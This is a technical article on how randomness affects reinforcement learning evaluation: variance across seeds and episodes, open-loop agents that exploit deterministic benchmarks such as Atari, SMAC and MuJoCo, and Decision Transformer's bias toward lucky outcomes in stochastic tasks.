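# Evaluating reinforcement learning algorithms in stochastic environments and across random seeds

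## Where does chance enter the evaluation of a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Its best-known successes are in games. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) names Atari, Go and poker, and lists robotics, finance and power grids among the possible applications. To test whether a new learning algorithm beats an old one, researchers usually train agents with each on the same simulated tasks and compare their scores. The two dominant collections of tasks are the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software through which agents play Atari 2600 games, and a set of simulated robot bodies that run on a physics engine called MuJoCo.

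A published score is typically an average over a handful of trained agents, each tested on some number of games. Chance affects that average during both training and testing, and the way to reduce its effect depends on the stage.

### A small example

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s, a, s')$, and a transition rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

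Picture a robot in an L-shaped corridor of four squares. It starts in A; B lies to the right of A, the corner C to the right of B, and the goal G above C. The robot can move right or up, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Each move costs 1 point. Reaching G pays 10 points and ends the attempt, and the experimenter stops any attempt after ten moves. One attempt from start to end is an *episode*, and the total reward it brings is the *return*. (Many algorithms work internally with a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less. Atari scores are plain sums.)

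A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, for instance "right in A and B, up in C". On a dry floor, this policy always takes the robot to G in three moves, for a return of 7. This environment is *deterministic*, meaning that a given action in a given state always has the same result. If the floor is slippery, so that each move fails with probability 0.2 and leaves the robot where it is, the environment is *stochastic*. The same policy then needs 3/0.8 = 3.75 moves on average, and its average return drops to about 6.25, with individual episodes varying around that average.

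The policy just described is *closed-loop*, because its actions depend on what the robot observes. An *open-loop* policy ignores observations and plays a fixed sequence, in this case right, right, then up until the episode ends. On the dry floor it also scores 7, so no number of dry-floor tests can distinguish the two policies. On the slippery floor it fails whenever either of the first two moves slips, which happens 36% of the time. The robot then pushes against a wall until the experimenter stops it, for a return of −10. The policy's average return on the slippery floor is about 0.7.

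One can write a good policy for the corridor by hand, but in an Atari game a learning algorithm has to find one, usually by starting from a neural network with random weights and adjusting them over millions of steps of play. One complete execution of this process is a *training run*, and it produces one trained agent. The program takes its random numbers from a generator, and a starting number, the *seed*, determines the generator's entire output. Different seeds give independent training runs of the same configuration.

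### The sources of chance

In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) traced the sources of randomness in the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Most of the following table comes from their list, with generated levels added.

| Source of chance | What varies | Alters which agent training produces | Alters a finished agent's test score |
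|---|---|---|---|
| Network initialisation | The starting weights | Yes | No |
| Exploration and data sampling | Random trial actions; which stored experiences the network learns from | Yes | No |
| Environment dynamics | Whether a move slips | Yes | Yes |
| Starting states and generated levels | Where an episode begins, what the maze looks like | Yes | Yes |
| The policy's own random choices | Which action it draws from its probabilities | Yes | Yes, unless the tester switches them off |
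| Hardware and software | The order of arithmetic operations | Yes | In principle |

*STORI* (2025), a benchmark built on modified Atari games, distinguishes randomness in the dynamics that depends on the agent's action (the slipping robot) from randomness that occurs whatever the agent does. It classifies "concept drift", a change in the environment's behaviour over time, as the second kind.

Starting states matter most when nothing else varies. If a deterministic game always begins in the same state and the policy makes no random choices, all hundred test games will be identical. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore began each of their hundred test games with a different prepared sequence of several dozen actions, so that the agent took over from a different position each time. When software generates the levels, as in many maze tasks, a separate seed determines where the walls and objects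 go.

Hardware is the least obvious source of chance. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends very slightly on the order of the additions (floating-point addition is not associative; *Reproducible by Seed?*, 2026). A graphics processor (GPU) splits its work among many parallel units, and the order of the additions can change from one run to the next. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes how these small differences add up in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs thousands of environments at once on a GPU, so that a fixed seed does not guarantee an identical run.

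Such tiny differences grow during training. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) changed only a single weight, by the smallest amount the number format allows, and the finished networks varied about as much as under any other source of chance. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that this sensitivity is strongest at the very start of training and fades quickly. Neither result is specific to reinforcement learning, which adds a feedback loop. The agent collects its own training data, so if its policy changes slightly, it encounters slightly different situations, learns something slightly different from them, and drifts further. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect.

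With enough care, an experimenter can remove all the randomness from a training run. Nagarajan and colleagues gave each source its own seeded generator, made the GPU's arithmetic deterministic, and got five identical training runs. The same program produced a different learning curve on a second machine with a different GPU and different software versions. Exact repetition is useful for finding bugs and checking published claims. But it doesn't show what another seed would have given, because a reproducible run is still only one sample of the runs the algorithm could have produced.

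### One agent, or the algorithm that made it

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to an individual laboratory rat, and an algorithm, with all its settings fixed, to a subspecies of rat. Observing one rat isn't enough to describe its subspecies, and testing one agent isn't enough to evaluate the algorithm that produced it, no matter how many episodes the test includes. A company about to install a particular controller should test that controller on many episodes. A researcher who claims that algorithm X is better than algorithm Y is talking about all the agents X and Y could produce, and so has to train many. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) accordingly measures variability across training runs separately from variability across repeated plays of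 one fixed policy.

It is easy to confuse variation between episodes played by one agent with variation between agents trained from different seeds. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained agents on five Atari games with three algorithms and ten seeds each, then recorded 100 episodes per agent. Scores varied widely within single agents. The games had no added randomness, so this variation probably came mostly from the policies' own random choices. In one case, all ten agents had similar score distributions, and a tester who ran only a few episodes with each would have mistaken chance for a difference between seeds. In another, on Q\*bert, the scores formed two clusters, and the average of 2,425 was among the rarest results.

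Luck in the test games also distorts the choice of which agent to use. If someone tests ten agents and keeps the one with the highest score, they have selected partly for luck, so that score overstates how well the agent will perform later. Testing the winner again on new games gives an unbiased estimate.

### The variance of an average score

How much do more runs help, and how much do more test games? Suppose researchers train $n$ agents, test each on $m$ episodes and report the overall average. Write the return of agent $i$ in episode $j$ as

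$$x_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the algorithm's true average, $a_i$ is how far agent $i$'s own long-run average lies from $\mu$, and $e_{ij}$ is the luck of one episode. Let $a_i$ have variance $\sigma_{run}^2$ and $e_{ij}$ variance $\sigma_{ep}^2$, both with mean zero.

Averaging the $m$ episodes of one agent cuts the episode variance to $\sigma_{ep}^2/m$. It does nothing to $a_i$, which all $m$ episodes share. The measured score of one agent therefore has variance $\sigma_{run}^2 + \sigma_{ep}^2/m$, and averaging over $n$ independent agents divides the whole by $n$:

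$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma_{run}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{ep}^2}{nm}$$

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger derive the same expression in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021). The expression assumes that runs are independent and that, for a given agent, episodes are independent. The square root of this variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the reported average and the true one.

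If the standard deviation is 100 points across training runs and 200 points across episodes, one agent's score varies twice as much from game to game as average scores vary from agent to agent.

| Runs $n$ | Episodes per run $m$ | Run term | Episode term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 2,000 | 80 | 45.6 |
| 5 | 200 | 2,000 | 40 | 45.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 40 | 32.2 |

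Doubling the test episodes from 100 to 200 barely reduces the error, while doubling the runs cuts it by nearly a third. With five runs, the error cannot fall below 44.7, however many episodes are tested. The two terms are equal when $m$ equals $\sigma_{ep}^2/\sigma_{run}^2$, here only 4 episodes, and well beyond that point further testing is wasted effort. This is inconvenient because test episodes take little compute and training runs take a lot.

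The ratio of run variance to episode variance differs a good deal between tasks. Among five simulated control tasks that Bjorck and colleagues measured, the run variance was about forty times the episode variance for a walking body and only a fifth of it for a reaching arm. Even for the arm, going from 10 to 100 test episodes per run would have reduced the standard error by a factor of at most 1.2. In *IMP-MARL* (2023), however, where agents plan the inspection and repair of infrastructure, repeated tests of one fixed set of networks showed that an average over 100 episodes could be off by up to 10%, and the researchers settled on 10,000 episodes.

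Generated levels add a further layer. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained 60 agents on small mazes and replayed each of them several times. With $L$ levels and $m$ plays of each level, the variance of an algorithm's average becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_{run}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{run \times level}^2}{nL} + \frac{\sigma_{ep}^2}{nLm} + \frac{\sigma_{level}^2}{L}$$

The second term covers levels that suit some agents better than others, and the last covers levels that are hard for every agent. The last term does not contain $n$, so more training runs do not reduce it. It cancels when two algorithms face the same fixed levels and the claim concerns only those levels, but it remains when the claim is about new levels. With 64 test mazes, it was too large for any number of training runs to estimate one algorithm's success rate on new mazes to within 5 percentage points.

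The share of variance between runs that comes from evaluation luck also depends on the score. For the final success rate, it was 16% with one kind of network and 37% with the other. For a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task, it was 76%, and replaying the same saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of 30.

Readers therefore need to check what a report means by "seeds." *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) uses the same two-level formula for physical robots, but its seeds are test configurations, so adding more of them doesn't show how results would change with retraining.

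### Variation is not uncertainty

The ± sign in a table of results can mean two different things. *Run-to-run variation* is how widely performance is spread over independent training runs. The *uncertainty of an estimate* is how far the computed average may lie from the true one. In the example above, going from 5 runs to 500 shrinks the standard error from 45.6 to 4.6, but the standard deviation between agents is still 100, so the performance of a single newly trained agent varies as much as before.

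Patterson and colleagues sort the common statistics on this basis. As runs accumulate, standard deviations and tolerance intervals (ranges meant to contain a stated share of all agents) settle at a fixed width, while confidence intervals, which bracket the unknown mean, shrink towards zero width. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it a misuse to report a confidence interval as if it described the variation between runs. An algorithm can have a tight interval around its mean and still fail outright in about 30% of its runs, as one did on a pendulum task in their experiments. Low variation is not enough to show that an algorithm is good either, because, as *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) points out, a method that fails every time also varies little between seeds.

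A deterministic environment removes only one source of chance. Suppose that in the worked example the game is deterministic and always starts in the same state, and the evaluated policy makes no random choices. The episode term is then zero, and if the agents still differ as much as before, the standard error over five runs falls only from 45.6 to 44.7. Initial weights, exploration, data sampling and arithmetic still make the agents differ between runs. When Nagarajan and colleagues trained DQN on a deterministic version of the Atari game Breakout and let only the initial weights vary, the final scores of five runs had a standard deviation equal to 44% of their mean. When only GPU arithmetic varied, it was 12%.

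## Can standard benchmarks be solved by an agent that ignores what it sees?

In the corridor example, a fixed list of moves scored as well on the dry floor as a policy that used its observations. The same is provably true of every task with a fixed starting state and deterministic transitions, however complicated.

### Why a fixed list of actions is enough

Suppose that the environment is deterministic and that every episode begins in state $s_1$ and lasts at most $T$ steps. An agent can then match the total reward of any deterministic policy $\pi$ without observing anything, by replaying the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that $\pi$ takes in one episode. The first action is taken in the same state as before, so it gives the same reward and leads to the same second state. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the total reward is also the same.

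If $\pi$ does choose at random, each list of actions still has one definite return $G(a_{1:T})$. The expected return of $\pi$ is an average of these, weighted by the probability that $\pi$ produces each list:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{a_{1:T}} P_\pi(a_{1:T})\, G(a_{1:T}) \;\le\; \max_{a_{1:T}} G(a_{1:T})$$

An average cannot exceed its largest member, so at least one fixed list of actions does at least as well as $\pi$. This holds for every policy, including the best one and those with memory, so some open-loop policy is optimal. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) states the version for teams of agents, in which some optimal joint policy needs only the time step and each agent's identity.

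The fixed start matters as much as the deterministic transitions, because a blind agent has to use one list of moves for all starts. If the corridor robot sometimes starts in B instead of A, the list "right, right, up" wastes one move against the wall and returns 7, where a robot that knew its position would get 8. The loss is small in this example but can be total in others.

The proof also doesn't show how hard it is to find a good list. With $A$ possible actions, there are $A^T$ lists of length $T$. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that on the worst deterministic task, any algorithm needs roughly $T \cdot A^T/2$ steps of play for an even chance of finding the optimal policy. An Atari joystick allows 18 actions, which gives 3.6 trillion lists of ten actions, and a game can involve thousands of decisions.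 Blind play is a practical concern only where many lists are good or where rewards along the way guide the search.

### How deterministic the common suites are

The original Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers. Machado and colleagues explain that in almost all games, the emulator inside the ALE starts from one fixed state and responds to a given sequence of actions in the same way every time. Other popular suites are largely similar.

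| Suite | How an episode starts | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, `NoFrameskip-v4` versions | One fixed state, unless the experimenter varies it | Deterministic |
| Atari, `ALE/...-v5` versions | One fixed state, unless the experimenter varies it | The previous action sometimes replaces the new one |
| MuJoCo tasks | A fixed pose plus a little random noise | Deterministic |
| DeepMind Control Suite (also built on MuJoCo) | Random in some tasks | Deterministic |
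| MiniGrid (small grid mazes) | An initial layout, which can vary | Deterministic by default |
| StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) | The same units in the same positions | Little randomness on many maps |

Experimenters often vary the start of an Atari game, but only slightly. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the Atari games used to evaluate three well-known algorithms (DQN, Rainbow and MuZero) began in one of only 30 states and were deterministic after that. No single list of actions is optimal for all 30 starts, but an agent could play optimally by storing one list for each and using the first screen to choose among them.

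A score labelled only "Atari" could come from a game with or without sticky actions, a setting that makes the game sometimes repeat the previous action. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the software, says on its *Environment Specifications* page that sticky actions have been enabled by default since version 0.5.0. However, most researchers load a game by a registered name that comes with its own settings, and the Foundation's *Environments* page lists two such names per game. One sets the probability of a repeat to 0.25. The other, `NoFrameskip-v4`, sets it to zero, and the page calls this "the most popular environment". The page also warns that a repeat probability of 0.25 can lower an agent's performance, so scores from the two are not comparable.

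According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page, the only randomness in the MuJoCo tasks is in the initial state, where Gaussian noise shifts a fixed starting position. The noise is small. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the Farama Foundation gives a default scale of 0.005 for the perturbations of position and velocity. The simulator's behaviour also changes slightly between MuJoCo versions because the order of arithmetic operations changes. This adds no randomness within a version, but a long memorised sequence of actions may stop working after an upgrade.

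### The Brute

Some of the ALE's developers wrote an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this determinism openly. Machado and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The Brute builds a tree whose root is the start of the game. Each node represents a history, meaning everything that has happened since the start, and each branch from a node is an action.
2. The first time the agent tries an action from a node, it stores the reward and the node that follows. One sample per branch is enough, because the same action after the same history always has the same result.
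3. At the end of the episode, the program works backwards along the path just played. It sets the value of each branch to the reward received there plus the value of the best known branch that follows, counting untried branches as minus infinity. The result is a lower bound on what the agent can achieve from that point, since it has already found a path that achieves it.
4. In the next episode, the agent follows the branches with the highest values. In effect it replays the best path found so far. Occasionally it takes a random action instead, and it does this less and less often at nodes it has visited many times.

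A random action may take the agent off the known tree, where all branches are untried and it picks among them at random. If the episode ends with a higher total reward, that path becomes the new one to replay. The stored histories include screen images, but in a deterministic game these add no information, since the actions already determine them. The Brute also cannot use what it learned on one screen when it meets a similar one elsewhere.

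Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning algorithms, DQN and Sarsa(λ), on five games. Sarsa(λ) is an older method that here estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of hand-designed image features. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, and its score is the average over its last 100 training episodes. The researchers then repeated the experiment with sticky actions at a probability of 0.25. The table shows mean scores over training runs (24 for the Brute and Sarsa(λ), 5 for DQN), with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

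| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky | Sarsa, deterministic | Sarsa, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 (1,018) | 308 (31) | 3,501 (420) | 3,123 (96) | 4,173 (872) | 3,411 (414) |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 (178) | 428 (18) | 4,687 (704) | 4,552 (849) | 2,098 (508) | 1,851 (407) |
| Freeway | 1.1 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.0) | 32.2 (0.1) | 31.6 (0.7) | 32.1 (0.4) | 31.8 (0.3) |
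| Seaquest | 621 (192) | 81 (7) | 1,397 (215) | 1,431 (162) | 1,340 (245) | 1,204 (190) |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 (226) | 148 (11) | 673 (18) | 687 (37) | 723 (86) | 583 (31) |

On deterministic Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN. With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its Asterix score and 90% of its Space Invaders score, and came last on both games. DQN lost 11% on Asterix and changed by no more than 3% on the other games. Sarsa lost up to 19%, but its scores stayed far above the Brute's.

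The collapse occurs because the same choice can lead to different histories when the game doesn't always carry out an action, and each history needs its own branch in the tree. If an agent switches to a new action at 20 successive decisions, the chance that every switch happens on time is 0.3% (0.75 to the power 20). Almost every episode therefore soon leaves the stored tree, and the Brute then has no stored results to guide its choices.

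The Brute also scored lowest of the three on the other three deterministic games. On Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, it scored 1.1 against DQN's 32.2. By the proof above, some fixed list of actions would match DQN there, but the Brute's search did not find it, probably because a crossing takes many moves in the right direction and earns nothing until it is complete. In 2015, under a different evaluation protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Learning algorithms have improved a great deal since then, so that result is better evidence about the benchmark than about how memorisation compares with learning today.

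All the algorithms in the table trained from scratch under sticky actions, so the figures don't show how a DQN agent trained in the deterministic game would cope if randomness appeared only at test time. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone (2015), whose results Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to answering that. It used HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks, on 61 Atari games. A memorising version did significantly worse when the games included mild randomness, whether idle moves at the start, occasional random actions or occasional repeats of the previous action. Another version, trained with random perturbations, scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better in the random ones.

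### Blind teams in StarCraft

The Brute is an artificial opponent that nobody would propose as a serious learning method. Ellis and colleagues instead tested two standard algorithms on SMAC without giving them any observations. SMAC has 14 scenarios, in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in AI. Hundreds of papers on multi-agent learning cite the benchmark.

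The algorithms were MAPPO, which adjusts the agents' policies directly, and QMIX, which learns the value of the team's combined actions. In the blind versions, each agent received only the time step and its own identity number. It could not see allies or enemies, so it could learn only which actions to favour at each time step. Both algorithms still used the full state of the game during training, but the trained agents acted without it. Ellis and colleagues trained blind QMIX only on the maps that blind MAPPO had not completely solved.

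Blind agents did worse overall, but the gap varied widely between maps. On `bane_vs_bane`, `3s5z`, `1c3s5z` and `2s3z`, the win rates of blind and sighted MAPPO were indistinguishable. On `8m_vs_9m` and `27m_vs_30m`, the sighted agents were clearly better, though the blind ones still won often. Blind MAPPO learned nothing on `2c_vs_64zg`, but blind QMIX did well there. There were only four maps where neither algorithm learned a good blind policy: `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, `corridor`, `6h_vs_8z` and `5m_vs_6m`.

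If only MAPPO had been tried on `2c_vs_64zg`, the map would have seemed to require observations. The four failures therefore don't prove that those maps can't be won blind. The algorithms tried may simply not have found a winning sequence of actions with the amount of training they had.

Ellis and colleagues also examined ordinary QMIX agents, which had trained with full observations. These agents assign a Q-value, an estimate of future reward, to the team's combined action. The researchers trained a second model to predict the Q-values from the time step alone, with every feature of the state and observations set to zero. The prediction error peaked at about 15% of the mean Q-value and was between 5% and 10% for most of an episode. Averaged over the episode, it was below 12% on every map tested except `5m_vs_6m`. Giving the model all the features did not reduce the error by much.

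This result is weaker evidence than the blind win rates. In a battle that usually unfolds in the same way, future reward depends heavily on how much of the battle is left, so the timestep alone predicts most of a Q-value. But the choice of which enemy to attack may depend on a difference of a few per cent in Q-value, which is within the prediction error. The blind win rates don't have this problem, because they measure what the actions achieve.

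SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' replacement for SMAC, draws each team's units at random from three types at the start of each battle. It also places them at random, either on one side of the map with the enemy as a mirror image, or in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals. Units have their true sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II (with a minimum attack range), whereas SMAC used the same ranges for every unit type.

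A blind version of MAPPO then failed to learn a good policy on any map, including maps where sighted agents won often. The Q-value test supported this result. Hiding all the features raised the prediction error by at most 7% of the mean Q-value on SMAC, but by at least 12% on SMACv2. These comparisons used three seeds, which is few for comparing agents that perform similarly, but failure on every map is hard to attribute to luck.

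SMACv2 removes the fixed start used in the proof but leaves the rules of combat unchanged. Its random starts test whether agents can adapt to the situation they find themselves in. They test less directly whether agents can recover from surprises in the middle of a battle.

Later work suggests that a related weakness is common in cooperative benchmarks. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, audited 37 scenarios, including SMAC and SMACv2 maps. They asked whether agents need to remember earlier observations, and found that agents with memory did reliably better in only 43% of the scenarios. In the rest, the current observation was enough. They also propose a graded measure of how far actions depend on what an agent sees, the mutual information between observation $O$ and action $A$ as a share of the action's entropy:

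$$\mathrm{OAR}^{norm} = \frac{I(O_t; A_t)}{H(A_t)}$$

The measure is 0 when the observation gives no information about the action, and 1 when it determines the action. But a high value does not prove that the agent needs its observations. In a deterministic game, an agent that plays a memorised list of actions sees the same screen each time it reaches a given step. Its observations, pooled over an episode, can therefore predict its actions perfectly even though it never used them.

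### Walking without feedback

An Atari game offers a few discrete actions, and a wrong one can end the game. The MuJoCo tasks involve continuous motion and balance, where feedback ought to matter more. Yet a very simple open-loop policy does fairly well on them, as Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, discovered. It moves each joint $i$ back and forth along a sine wave:

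$$q_i^{des}(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

Here $q_i^{des}$ is the desired joint position, $a_i$ the size of the swing, $b_i$ its centre and $\varphi_i$ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, and all joints share these two speeds. The formula does not depend on the robot's state, so a computer can work out all the desired positions in advance. The policy has about a dozen adjustable numbers, and a general-purpose search method tunes them by trying settings and comparing the returns.

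Raffin and colleagues tested it on five tasks against several algorithms, including Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), two standard methods for training neural-network controllers. They trained each method for one million steps with ten seeds. The table gives mean returns with standard errors.

| Task | Open-loop oscillators | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 ± 6 | 796 ± 116 | 4,514 ± 352 |
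| HalfCheetah | 2,400 ± 31 | 1,770 ± 254 | 10,538 ± 286 |
| Hopper | 1,241 ± 30 | 1,817 ± 312 | 4,039 ± 118 |
| Swimmer | 356 ± 0 | 334 ± 18 | 240 ± 39 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 ± 261 | 1,817 ± 312 | 3,192 ± 184 |

Across the five tasks, the oscillators are about level with PPO. (The published PPO figures for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, down to the standard error, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.) SAC is far ahead on every task except Swimmer, and the oscillators reach 23% to 47% of its score on those four. With three times the training budget, the oscillators do better, for instance 2,500 on Walker2d, but still do not catch up with SAC. The study shows that a MuJoCo score in PPO's range is no evidence that a policy makes good use of its observations, but it does not show that a blind agent solves these tasks.

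Two features of the method complicate even that conclusion. First, the oscillators only set target positions for the joints. A standard low-level controller converts these into motor torques by comparing each target with the joint's actual position and speed, so the system still uses feedback that the policy doesn't receive. Raffin and colleagues treat the controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually come with one. Second, the sine waves build in the knowledge that walking is rhythmic, which PPO and SAC have to discover.

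The Brute succeeds because the game repeats itself exactly, and small disturbances ruin it. If the oscillators' blind walking depended on exact repetition too, it would fail on a physical robot, where friction, motor behaviour and starting position never exactly match the simulation. Raffin and colleagues tested this on a cat-sized four-legged robot with springs in its joints. They trained the oscillators and SAC in simulation, then ran each for ten episodes on the robot.

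| Mean speed | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Open-loop oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The blind gait kept about two-thirds of its speed and was the fastest walk anyone had recorded for that robot. SAC's policy sent rapid, jerky commands that the motors could not follow well. The researchers deliberately made the comparison hard on SAC by using none of the usual remedies, such as varying the simulator during training or penalising jerky movement. The oscillators' result is more informative here, because an open-loop gait that works on a real robot does not work only because a simulator is deterministic. It probably works because the body's own dynamics are stable, so the legs return to the same cycle after a small disturbance without any correction from the policy. But in the MuJoCo tasks, the oscillators lost performance when random pushes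 struck the robot about 50 times per episode, and an open-loop policy cannot get up after a fall.

More surprisingly, replaying recorded actions without feedback worked almost as well as using feedback in a physical experiment on a chaotic fluid flow. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, Terpin and D'Andrea (2025) trained agents to raise or lower the drag on a cylinder in a tabletop water channel by rotating it, which leaves a chaotic wake. Agents that observed the flow raised the drag by 25.5% or cut it by 32.4%, depending on the task. When the researchers replayed the recorded actions with no observations, the drag rose by 23.2% or fell by 32.1%.

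They then trained new agents without the flow images. These agents still received the drag measurement and the motor speed, so they were only partly blind. They learned to reduce drag by 31.4%, but did not learn to increase it substantially in any of the ten runs, where the average gain was 1.8%. Most action sequences that succeed in raising the drag lower it at first, which misleads an agent that can't see the flow. The agents needed the observations to discover a good sequence of actions, but hardly needed them to carry it out.

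### Testing a benchmark for blind solutions

These experiments suggest a way to check a benchmark before relying on it. A researcher can train the usual algorithm with its observations replaced by the time step (plus the agent's identity, in a team), keeping everything else the same, including the number of training runs. If the resulting agent scores as well as the ordinary one, a high score on that task is not evidence that an agent can react to events.

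If blind training fails, an open-loop solution may still exist, as the water channel and `2c_vs_64zg` both show. The next step is to record the actions of agents that trained with full observations and replay them in fresh episodes, with the benchmark's usual variety of starting states. This requires no further training. If a replay scores nearly as well as the live agent, the benchmark has an open-loop solution that blind training missed.

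When either version succeeds, repeating the test with small disturbances during the episode helps to show why. A memorised path through Asterix should fail almost at once, while a stable gait should degrade gradually as the disturbances grow.

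## Which algorithms look better on deterministic tasks than they are?

Suppose a bet wins 10 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 2. Its average value is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points, so an agent should refuse it if it can take a guaranteed 1 point instead. But a learning algorithm that values each action by the best result it has seen so far values the bet at 10 after a single win, and prefers it to the guaranteed point from then on. The chance of at least one win is 52% after seven tries and 90% after 22, so more data makes the mistake more likely. An algorithm that averages its results gets closer to −0.8 as data accumulates.

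An algorithm can look better on deterministic tasks than it is if it credits actions with lucky outcomes. This error does no harm in a deterministic environment, where an action's best result is also its average. The error is easy to see in the Brute, which stores one result per action. Some widely used algorithms make the same error, or a similar one, in ways that are harder to see.

### Imitating lucky episodes

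Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns from a fixed collection of recorded episodes and does no further play of its own (this setting is known as offline reinforcement learning). Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *ACT*, describe the procedure:

1. For each step $t$ of a recorded episode, the program adds up the rewards from that step to the end. This sum, $\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} r_{t'}$, is the return-to-go.
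2. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, learns to predict the recorded action from the returns-to-go, states and actions up to that point.
3. At test time, the user supplies a high target return, and the network outputs the kind of action that went with such returns in the recordings. The program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives and repeats the process.

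In effect, the agent imitates the episodes that reached the target. The method never estimates an action's average return. In the bet above, only the episodes in which the bet won reach a target of 10, so an agent given that target always bets and averages −0.8. A target of 1 would lead it to choose the safe action, but according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the initial target above the highest theoretically possible return.

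A more modest target doesn't always help either. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a task with a single decision and three actions, which the recorded player chose equally often. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, and the milder gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the user asks for a return of 1, two-thirds of the matching episodes took the safe action and one-third took the mild gamble and won. An agent that imitates this mixture earns on average

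$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) = -0.17$$

even though a guaranteed 1 was available. The episodes in which the same gamble lost are missing from the selection, because they did not return 1. More recordings would leave the proportions as they are, so unlimited data does not cure the problem.

Paster and colleagues prove when such a method can be trusted. They call a target consistently achievable if an agent aiming for it reaches it every time. For a network that reproduces the recorded frequencies exactly, this holds if and only if

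$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, \text{target reached})$$

The condition requires chance events to have the same probabilities in episodes that reached their target as in all episodes with the same actions. The mild gamble violates this because it wins 50% of the time overall but 100% of the time in episodes that returned 1. Deterministic environments always meet the condition because the actions determine every state. The standard offline benchmarks, built on MuJoCo and Atari, are deterministic or nearly deterministic, so they could not expose the flaw.

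The remedy, ESPER, replaces the return of a single episode with the average return of a group of similar episodes. One network sorts the episodes into groups. Its training favours groups that help predict the agent's actions and penalises groups that help a second network predict the next state. For example, "episodes in which the agent gambled" is a good group, but "episodes in which the gamble won" is a bad one because membership reveals the outcome. ESPER then trains a Decision Transformer on the group averages.

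Paster and colleagues compared both methods with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline method that estimates average values and deliberately errs on the low side. Besides the gambling task, they used two games:

- In Connect Four, the opponent neglects the rightmost column 20% of the time. Some of the recordings come from a player who always drops pieces there, which wins only if the opponent fails to block. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.
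- In a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, the agent earns 1 point for making a tile of value 128 and nothing otherwise. The recordings mix random play with that of a trained expert.

The table shows the best average return each method reached, with the standard deviation over three seeds in brackets. The maximum return is 1 on every task.

| Method | Gambling | Connect Four | 2048 (simplified) |
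|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | −0.02 (0.24) | 0.8 (0.07) | 0.57 (0.05) |
| CQL | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.61 (0.05) | 0.70 (0.09) |
| ESPER | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.99 (0.03) | 0.81 (0.06) |

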